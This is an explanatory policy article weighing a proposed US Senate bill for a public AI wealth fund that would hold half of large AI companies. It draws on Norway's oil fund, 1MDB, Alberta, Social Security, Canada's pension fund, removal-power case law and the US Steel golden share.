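1MDB had little money of its own, so it borrowed, including $6.5 billion through bonds that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2012 and 2013. American prosecutors estimate that officials and their associates stole about $4.5 billion between 2009 and 2015, partly by sending money to companies with names similar to those of real business partners. About $681 million arrived in Najib's personal bank accounts in 2013, which he said was a gift from Saudi Arabia.

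As investigators made progress in 2015, Najib replaced the attorney general and dismissed his deputy prime minister, who had criticised the fund. He stayed in power until his party lost the 2018 election. In 2020, a Malaysian court convicted him of abuse of power and money laundering in a case involving a former 1MDB subsidiary.

1MDB lacked Norway's separation between ministers and individual investments. Other Norwegian rules would also have helped, because a fund that can't take on debt and buys mostly listed shares offers few opportunities for theft. Outsiders couldn't check the value of 1MDB's private deals as they could the price of a listed share.

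The United States could more easily prevent this kind of theft if its AI fund held listed shares. The danger is greater with unlisted developers, because an official could sell the public's shares to an ally at a low price and defend the price as a reasonable estimate.

### Alberta: deposits that stopped

The Canadian province of Alberta lost its opportunity to save through lawful budget decisions. In 1976 it created the Heritage Fund and began paying in 30% of its income from oil and other non-renewable resources. In the early 1980s the government cut that share to 15% and started moving the fund's investment income into the ordinary budget. After oil prices crashed, the government stopped the regular deposits in 1987.

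The fund held about C$12 billion at that point and had hardly grown a decade later. By 2025 it held roughly C$30 billion. Norway has only slightly more people and made its first deposit 20 years after Alberta, yet its fund is about 100 times as large. Norway earned more from its oil and taxed it more heavily, so rules don't explain the whole difference. But Alberta could stop saving with an ordinary vote and give voters lower taxes instead. Alaska's constitution requires the state to keep making deposits and protects the principal.

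The same could happen to an AI fund. Under S. 4825, the levy on later share issues would keep the public's half from shrinking, but Congress could repeal it in any year when companies complained that it was holding back investment. Yearly gifts from the companies would be even easier to stop.

Under the Santiago Principles, a government should publish its rules for deposits. It can do that without depositing anything, so the principles would not have saved the Heritage Fund.

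### Why an AI fund could not simply copy Norway

| | Norway's fund | S. 4825 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Highest return at an acceptable risk | Worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency |
| Investments | Thousands of companies and bonds, all abroad | AI companies, mostly American |
| Stake in one company | At most 10% of the votes | 50% |
| Yearly spending | About 3%, by political agreement | Up to 5%, if Congress approves |
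| Manager | Central bank | Commission inside the Treasury |
| Government borrowing | The law restricts it while the fund has money | No restriction |

Norway can't do much to raise the value of its Nvidia shares, because it doesn't make the rules that Nvidia depends on. The American government decides where Nvidia may sell its chips, buys AI services for its own agencies and regulates AI companies' products. If a public fund also gave the government ownership of half the industry, officials could make the fund look successful by relaxing a rule, or hurt a company whose owner had annoyed the president.

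A large stake would also be much harder to sell. Norway could sell its 1.28% of Nvidia over a few months without disturbing the market much, but a government that owned half of the company could not. That government would have more reason to protect the company from competitors or failure. S. 4825 forbids the fund from bailing out an AI company, but the ban covers only the fund's own money, so Congress could still pay for a bailout with other tax revenue.

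Giving a commission five aims adds to the problem, because the commission could justify almost any decision by one of them, and the public would have no index for judging its performance. Norway's managers have to defend their choices by the return they earn, which the public can compare with an index.

The federal government borrows close to $2 trillion a year to cover its deficit. If Congress adopted Norway's rule against borrowing while the fund had money, covering the deficit would use up a $7 trillion fund in less than four years. Without such a rule, every budget crisis would bring proposals to sell the shares.

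American voters might also care less about the fund than Norwegians do about theirs, because an annual payout of 5% of $7 trillion would cover only about 5% of federal spending, compared with 27% in Norway. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, thinks an AI fund would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, and fears Washington has little of any of these.

If the government gradually sold its AI shares and invested the proceeds in a global index, the fund would be much more like Norway's, though the state would still be in debt.

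### The argument over Social Security

Americans have argued about government shareholding since the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935, which created the federal pension system, originally called for a large reserve built from payroll taxes. According to the Hoover Institution, policymakers discussed putting it into shares and company bonds. Business groups objected, as did Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who supported the pensions but feared giving Washington so much power over companies. Congress limited the reserve to special Treasury securities, and within four years it had largely abandoned the idea of a large reserve.

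The argument resumed in January 1999, when President Clinton proposed using part of the budget surplus to buy shares for Social Security. The White House estimated that the government would end up owning about 4% of the stock market, through index funds run by private managers.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, opposed investing Social Security money in shares. He doubted that even "Herculean efforts" could protect the investments from political pressure in the long run. He argued that politicians would push money towards favoured uses, so investment would become less productive and future workers would have less to share with pensioners. He also pointed out that buying shares would not create new saving. If Social Security bought $100 billion of shares instead of Treasury bonds, private investors would end up with $100 billion more in bonds and $100 billion less in shares.

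The second objection is right about purchases, but if the aim is to share profits, a gain for the public could still be worth having. The first is a prediction about politics. In response, two supporters, the economists Henry Aaron and Robert Reischauer, proposed an independent board modelled on the Federal Reserve, whose members would serve long, overlapping terms. The board could buy only index funds, and private managers would vote the shares. The government could then favour a company only by changing the law in public.

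Supporters could also point to the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement plan for federal employees, which had invested in index funds since the late 1980s with very little interference. It now manages about $1 trillion, which makes it the best American test of Greenspan's prediction.

The plan did well for three decades, but in May 2020 the Trump administration pressed its board to drop a planned switch to an international index that included Chinese companies. The board postponed the switch within days, and in 2023 it chose an index that excluded China. There were serious arguments against investing in China, but the episode fits Greenspan's claim that pressure eventually succeeds. It also suggests that index funds limit the damage, because the dispute concerned one index and did not extend to individual American companies.

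Congress did not adopt Clinton's plan, but in 2001 it allowed railroad workers' pension reserves to be invested in shares. A separate trust manages the reserves. The unions choose three of its trustees, the railroads choose three, and those six choose a seventh.

### Canada's pension fund

In the 1990s, Canada's national pension plan was on course to run out of money. For decades it had lent most of its spare money to the provinces at favourable interest rates. In 1997, at about the time Americans were debating a similar change, the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions and create an independent investor, now called CPP Investments.

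The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board manages more than C$700 billion. An independent process selects its directors for their professional expertise, according to the Hoover Institution. The board, not a minister, appoints the managers and decides how to invest. The law keeps the money separate from the government's own finances.

The strongest protection is that the federal parliament can't rewrite the arrangement alone. Major changes need the consent of at least seven of the ten provinces, together containing at least two-thirds of the population. Different parties usually govern these provinces, so a prime minister who wanted the fund to rescue a car factory would have to persuade several political opponents.

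CPP Investments can buy shares at home and takes large stakes in private businesses, so a fund doesn't need all of Norway's restrictions to keep its independence. Canadian politicians and business leaders press it to invest more in Canada. In 2024 about 90 executives signed an open letter asking governments to change pension fund rules to encourage this. Greenspan was right to expect such pressure, but Canada has so far resisted most of it.

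Two features of the Canadian fund would be hard to reproduce in an AI fund. Workers and employers pay into it and expect a pension in return, so a government that took its money would be taking something people had paid for. And the United States has nothing like the provinces' veto, because Congress can change an ordinary federal law without the states' consent.

### What American law can protect

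A statute is the easiest protection to create, but also the easiest to remove, because one Congress can't stop the next from repealing its laws. Repeal still requires both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, so an established fund would have some protection whenever the parties shared power.

The "trust fund" that S. 4825 would create has less protection than its name suggests, because in federal budgeting the term is mainly a label for money that Congress has set aside for a purpose. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, even after paying in for years. People who had paid nothing into an AI fund would have an even weaker claim to future dividends.

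A trust outside the government, like the railroad workers' trust, would offer stronger protection. If Congress permanently gave it the shares and named citizens as the beneficiaries, taking the shares back might require compensation. But courts look at what a body does as well as what the law calls it. Trustees who used half the votes in the AI industry to carry out federal policy would look like government officials, and the Constitution gives the president a role in appointing such officials.

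A constitutional amendment could protect the fund's principal, as Alaska's does. It would need a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. The states last ratified a newly proposed amendment in 1971.

S. 4825 relies instead on an independent commission. The president would appoint seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists that congressional leaders submit. No more than four could belong to one party. To keep AI companies from capturing the commission, the bill excludes anyone who worked for one in the previous two years and bans commissioners from taking jobs with one for five years after they leave. The president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit meant to keep him from controlling the commission.

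### *Trump v. Slaughter*

That phrase comes from the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump fired two of them in March 2025 without claiming that they had done anything wrong, and one, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the month Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed independent commissions.

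The ruling directly covers only the FTC, and the Court did not fully define executive power. But it said an agency exercises that power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", as the FTC does by issuing regulations, deciding cases and suing companies.

Sanders's commission would do none of those things. Supporters could argue that it would only vote shares, as any investor does. An earlier case, *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), makes that argument look weak. The Court struck down removal protection for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* recounts. The agency was running the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and its defenders said it was only acting in the companies' place. The Court answered that interpreting a law to carry out Congress's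 instructions is the essence of executive power. Sanders's commission would have to interpret "worker welfare" and "public safety" and use its votes to impose those interpretations on companies.

The Federal Reserve remains an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for its governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the ruling as narrow. An AI fund would have no such tradition. The nearest early precedent is a commission that the first Congress created in 1790 to buy back federal debt. Its members included the Vice President and the Chief Justice, whom a president can't fire, but its purchases needed the president's approval.

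The removal protection in S. 4825 would therefore probably fail in court, and a judge might strike out that clause and leave the rest in force. The president could then fire every commissioner, while the fund still held half the votes in the country's AI companies. Congress would struggle to take that power back because, as Justice Gorsuch noted about existing commissions, a president would probably veto any law that reduced it.

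A president who could fire the commissioners would still have to choose replacements from the congressional lists and get them through the Senate. This would constrain the president when the other party controlled Congress, but very little when the president's own party controlled both houses. A president might also challenge the lists in court.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other rules that might survive, such as requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before a commission can act. If a seven-member commission needed five votes to act and no party could hold more than four seats, the president's party could not act alone. If the president fired the other three members, the remaining four still could not act. The fund's votes would go unused, and private owners would control the companies. That is a poor result for supporters of public control, but it is safer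 than giving those votes to the president.

Congress could also write into the law that the fund loses its votes if a court strikes down the commissioners' protection. A fund that only held an index and paid out the return would have a better chance of keeping an independent board, because it would not impose policy on anyone. Even if it lost in court, a president who took control of it would gain much less power over the companies.

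## Who votes the public's shares

A government that owns part of an AI company has three main options for shareholder votes. It could hold shares without votes and leave decisions to private owners. It could vote as an ordinary investor would, to protect the value of its shares. Or it could use its votes to change what AI companies do, which is the aim of S. 4825.

The US government has little independent voting power at Intel because it has promised to vote its shares with the board on most questions. This favors the managers by making them harder to remove. The effect is modest with a 9.9% stake, but if a government had to vote half of a company's shares with the board, the other shareholders could never outvote the managers.

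Norway's oil fund votes to protect its returns. In 2025 it opposed a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, partly because the award would dilute other owners. More than 75% of the votes supported the package. A shareholder with about 1% of a company can object but rarely decides the outcome, which is one reason other countries tolerate Norway's shareholdings.

### The commission in S. 4825

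S. 4825, a U.S. Senate bill, would give all the votes on the public's half to an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. Five of its seven seats would be reserved for a representative of labour, a representative of public safety or national security, and one expert each in public investment funds, AI and privacy. The other two members, the chair and vice-chair, would need no particular background.

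The Senate majority leader would write the lists of candidates for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would write the lists for the other three. The minority party's leaders would write none, although its senior committee members would have to be consulted on five seats. If the bill were in force in January 2027, Democrats would write every list from which President Trump had to choose. Members would serve five-year terms that the bill doesn't stagger, so one president could fill the whole commission at once.

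The commission would also elect as many representatives to each company's board as its shares allow. This might let the fund take every seat, although Senator Sanders describes it as equal representation. In a contested election at most American companies, the candidates with the most votes win. If the fund voted its entire 50% stake and private shareholders cast 80% of their votes, the fund would have 50% of all possible votes and they would have 40%.

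Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, who can sue them if they don't. The commission's representatives would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety and the fund's other goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". If a board delayed a model for safety reasons and the delay cost $20 billion, private owners would bear half the loss but could not challenge the decision for serving a public goal. They could still sue a representative who took a bribe, but that representative could easily describe the vote as good for workers or safety.

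S. 4825 would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter. Norway's fund publishes its votes five days before each meeting, which gives critics time to object. The bill also requires a yearly report on what "each commissioner" does on company boards, but another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards. The drafters presumably meant the commission's representatives on the boards.

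Finally, the commission could not use its votes to coordinate how competing AI companies behave.

### The case for public control

Supporters of voting shares point out that AI companies' decisions affect everyone, but only their directors and shareholders have a vote. In a New York Times essay, Senator Sanders argued that votes and board seats would let the government stop companies from harming people and press them to act in the public interest. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the central question is whether the public will have a meaningful say as a few companies remake work and public debate. They also criticise the Trump administration for acquiring its stakes with little public discussion.

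A seat on the board offers early information, which regulation often doesn't. A regulator may learn about a dangerous product after its release, while a director can see the test results and the launch schedule beforehand. Directors can also respond to a particular case without waiting for Congress to write a general rule.

Wilkins and Tucker point to Volkswagen as an example of public ownership that limits how many jobs move abroad. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the company's votes, enough to block major decisions, and employees hold half the seats on its supervisory board. Volkswagen wanted to close German factories in 2024, but instead agreed with its union to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory layoffs. The state's votes probably helped soften the cuts, but Volkswagen's workers also had a strong union and legal rights.

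S. 4825 would do less for most workers whom AI replaces, because the public would have no votes in companies that only use AI. The public's representatives could protect an AI supplier's own staff, but they could protect call-centre workers at other companies only by stopping the supplier from selling its product.

The argument is stronger for safety, because the developer itself decides how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it. But a director has only one vote on a single company's board, while a law could require the same tests of every developer, including those below the bill's $200 million threshold.

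### Political control of companies

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects officials to use board seats for political ends. It predicts that suppliers would start to ask "who has the best relationship with the White House" and that private directors would change their votes for fear of retaliation. Companies could also use their public directors to lobby for government contracts or for rules that keep out new rivals. David Sacks fears that officials would use the companies' AI systems to watch citizens and rewrite history.

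The best American evidence is the government's golden share in US Steel, a single share with special powers. The government required it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for $14.1 billion. The share pays no dividends and carries no votes beyond its special powers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). But US Steel needs the government's consent to close plants, move jobs abroad or relocate its headquarters, and the government can appoint one director.

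The company's charter names Donald J. Trump and requires his written consent while he is president, as Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* points out. At other times, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold that power, according to S&P Global.

The administration used this power within three months. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, where about 800 people worked. It soon reversed the decision, and the White House credited "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics (2025). Nikki Budzinski, the local Democratic congresswoman, celebrated the reversal.

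Supporters of public control can fairly count this as a success, since it took only weeks for a public veto to keep a plant running. It also shows how quickly one politician can turn such a veto into a personal tool. Nobody had to hold a hearing, apply a published standard or explain why this plant mattered more than another. The cost to US Steel is hard to judge, because in December 2025 the company decided to restart a blast furnace at Granite City to meet demand.

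China's "special management shares" give the state a similar power in companies that handle information. In 2021 state investors linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. State investors have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo, a social network, and the technology group Alibaba. The board seats give the state a say in decisions about what users can see.

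The Chinese government could already censor these companies without owning shares. In 2020 it stopped the stock-market listing of Ant, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The special shares are therefore weak evidence that ownership causes political control, but they show that the size of a stake is a poor guide to the influence it brings. The 1% stake in ByteDance's subsidiary gave the Chinese government more influence than the American government gets from its 9.9% of Intel.

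American courts would give AI companies more protection. Still, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the commissioners in S. 4825. That would give the president the kind of power over every large AI company that the government used over U.S. Steel's Granite City plant, which might include deciding which political questions a chatbot refuses to answer.

### A government that depends on AI profits

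Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier worry more about companies influencing the government. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that public ownership would give officials a reason to remove regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competition. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's stake would double too, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

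Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute raises the same conflict from the opposite political side. In a post quoted by Leddy, he writes of AI companies that the government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them", so it can't stay neutral if it also owns part of them.

A larger public stake adds more to the conflict. Suppose AI companies are worth $14 trillion, the figure implied by Senator Sanders's estimate, and a safety rule reduces their value by 10%. If the companies pay the full 21% tax on profits, the Treasury would lose about $370 billion in future tax revenue even without a stake. A 5% stake would add a loss of $70 billion. The 50% stake in S. 4825 would add $700 billion, nearly tripling the Treasury's total loss.

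Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a warning, arguing that its fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener and that the government's dependence on them has held back climate action. But the fund owns small stakes in foreign oil companies. Norway's dependence on oil comes mostly from its own oilfields, through a 78% tax on oil profits, direct ownership of part of the fields, and a two-thirds stake in Equinor that the government holds outside the fund.

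Norway's climate record is mixed too. In 1991, it introduced a carbon tax that covered offshore producers, earlier than almost any other country. But it still offers companies new areas to explore, and its emissions have fallen far less than the European Union's since 1990. This supports the worry that a state regulates an industry less strictly when it depends on that industry's revenue. Yet more than half of Norway's oil income usually comes from taxes, which Sanders and Schneier recommend as the better way to share the wealth from AI.

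Until 2010 a single US agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected royalties from offshore oil and enforced safety rules on the rigs. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers that year, the government broke up the agency, and a presidential commission concluded that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety.

### Norway's pause in ethical divestment

In November 2025 Norway faced a conflict over technology companies. An independent Council on Ethics had long recommended companies for exclusion, meaning the fund sells its shares in them and buys no more. Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice between 2015 and 2025, according to *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. One was the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose machines the Israeli military used, and the US State Department disapproved of its exclusion.

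The council was also investigating several technology companies, and a United Nations expert had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in a report on businesses linked to Israel's occupation. The fund's six largest shareholdings were all in technology companies and made up about 10% of its value, according to the investment magazine IPE. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg argued that the fund could hardly remain a global index fund if it couldn't own the world's largest companies.

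Parliament voted to pause new exclusions, with the Labour government relying on conservative votes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025). Norges Bank could still talk to companies, vote and sell shares within its normal investment limits, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). But the council could only pass its concerns about companies to the bank and stopped publishing those assessments.

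A government-appointed committee proposed permanent rules in October 2026. Under these rules, Norges Bank would usually try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Tveitdal reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) that financial concerns could sometimes outweigh ethical ones.

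The bank would also have to consider whether an exclusion left the fund broad enough and whether the company's home country might retaliate. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, objects that this protects American technology companies, which he calls "too big to exclude", because of both their size and their government's power.

Norway's pause supports the argument about dependence better than its oil policy does. Tollersrud (2026) points out in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* that the country's welfare state now relies heavily on the fund's returns, and Norway set aside its ethical rules when they threatened the fund's largest holdings. But fear of American retaliation also contributed to the decision, and the United States would have less reason to fear another government's reaction.

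The pause also restricted Norway as an investor but did not restrict its regulators. In 2023 Norway's data protection authority fined Meta 1 million kroner a day for breaking privacy law, even though the fund owned billions of dollars of Meta's shares. The fund held only about 1% of Meta, and the regulator had no role in managing the fund.

### One owner across competing companies

A shareholder in one company wants it to take customers from its rivals. A shareholder who owns the rivals too may prefer that it didn't. If a decision changes company A's profit by ΔA and company B's by ΔB, an owner with a fraction *a* of A and *b* of B gains

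*a* × ΔA + *b* × ΔB

Suppose company A could cut its prices and win enough customers to raise its profit by $10 billion, but this would lower company B's profit by $15 billion. Someone who owns 10% of A and none of B would gain $1 billion. A public fund that owns half of each company would gain $5 billion and lose $7.5 billion, so it does better if A keeps its prices high. Customers would then pay more, and most of them are citizens who own the fund.

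Economists disagree about how much it matters when competing companies share large investors, which they call common ownership. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that American air fares were 3–7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had not shared large investors. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reexamined the airlines in 2022 and concluded that the measure of common ownership was linked to prices because it included the airlines' market shares, not because of who owned the airlines. A study of breakfast cereals found that companies set prices as if they cared only about their own profits.

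The critics also ask how the effect would work, since an index fund with 7% of each airline doesn't set fares. This objection is much weaker against S. 4825, because one commission would hold half the votes in each company and choose directors with the same instructions. The airline studies can't show how large the effect would be, because no investor in them had nearly that much control.

Investors can lawfully own shares in competing companies, so the American Action Forum overstates the law when it describes common ownership as generally illegal. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, does bar one person from serving on the boards of two competitors. The commission could send a different person to each board, but antitrust officials have sometimes treated two representatives of the same investor as one person.

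The bill's ban on coordination is meant to prevent this problem, but it would also keep the commission from controlling the pace of AI development. If the commission made OpenAI and Anthropic each delay a model by six months, it would be coordinating how they compete. If it delayed only OpenAI's model, customers could move to Anthropic. A law that applied to every developer would avoid this dilemma without requiring the public to own shares.

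### Building public AI instead

Sanders and Schneier would leave the companies in private hands and have public institutions build their own AI models, which they call an AI Public Option. Private companies would have to match or beat the public model to win customers, much as a public health insurer could put pressure on private ones.

Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and public servants built on a public supercomputer, using appropriately licensed data. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best private models but rate it far higher on transparency and compliance with European law.

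Apertus also shows how far a public model would have to go to compete with those of the leading developers. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six computing operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10^24 in this case. That is below the threshold at which S. 4825 would count a model as an AI service. Competing with the leading developers would cost far more, since Anthropic alone has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing.

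A cheaper public model could still help schools, courts and researchers, and building it would give the government experts in the technology. It would not produce a social dividend or stop a private company from releasing something dangerous. Sacks's fear also applies more strongly to a model that officials run than to a small stake in a private developer. Apertus reduces that risk because its makers published the model and its training methods, so outsiders can inspect it and run their own copies.

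### Limiting the risks

Non-voting shares would remove the most direct route to political control. The government would still have a financial reason to avoid safety rules that cut profits, because those rules would lower the value of voting and non-voting shares alike. The public would also depend on other shareholders to protect its investment. Private shareholders usually want high profits too, but a founder with most of the votes could approve a huge pay award for himself or sell the company's assets cheaply to another business he owns. The public could keep the right to vote on such deals and give up its other voting rights.

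The fund could also use mirror voting, dividing its votes in the same proportions as private shareholders. If they vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, so does the fund. This is more neutral than siding with the board, as the government does at Intel, because private shareholders can still remove bad managers.

The government could pass the votes to citizens, which would suit people who want public influence but distrust the president. Few citizens would use them, given that individual Americans vote only about 30% of the shares they own directly. Fund companies such as BlackRock and Vanguard let some investors choose a general voting policy, which takes much less effort than studying each proposal.

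A panel of randomly chosen citizens could study the questions in depth. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and the political scientist Hélène Landemore have proposed such assemblies for investment funds. A panel could decide, for example, how much profit the public should give up for more safety testing, and professional managers would then apply its decision. Politicians would struggle to pack a panel drawn by lot. But whoever briefed the members would greatly influence them, and companies would resist showing them confidential test results.

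Separating the owner from the regulator is easier to arrange. The OECD recommends it for state-owned companies, and the United States did it for offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon. The US Steel golden share breaks this principle. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President* (Trump, 2025), the president writes that he holds the share himself. The copy in the Federal Register names William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the share's powers. Kimmitt's agency investigates unfairly cheap steel imports and sets duties on them, so the official who can stop US Steel from closing a plant also helps protect it from foreign competition.

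S. 4825 does little better, because it puts the commission inside the Treasury, which would also decide each year how much computing power makes a model subject to the levy. Congress could move the commission elsewhere, but the owner and the regulator would still answer to the same president, and Congress would still want the dividends.

Holding shares in the whole market would weaken the conflict of interest. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, a fund that owned only those companies would lose 10%. A fund with 40% of its money in them would lose 4%, or less if the rule protected its banks and hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks. A fund that owned only a percent or two of each company could not realistically run them or stop them from competing. But Norway found that even a fund with shares in thousands of companies can become reluctant to give up its largest holdings.
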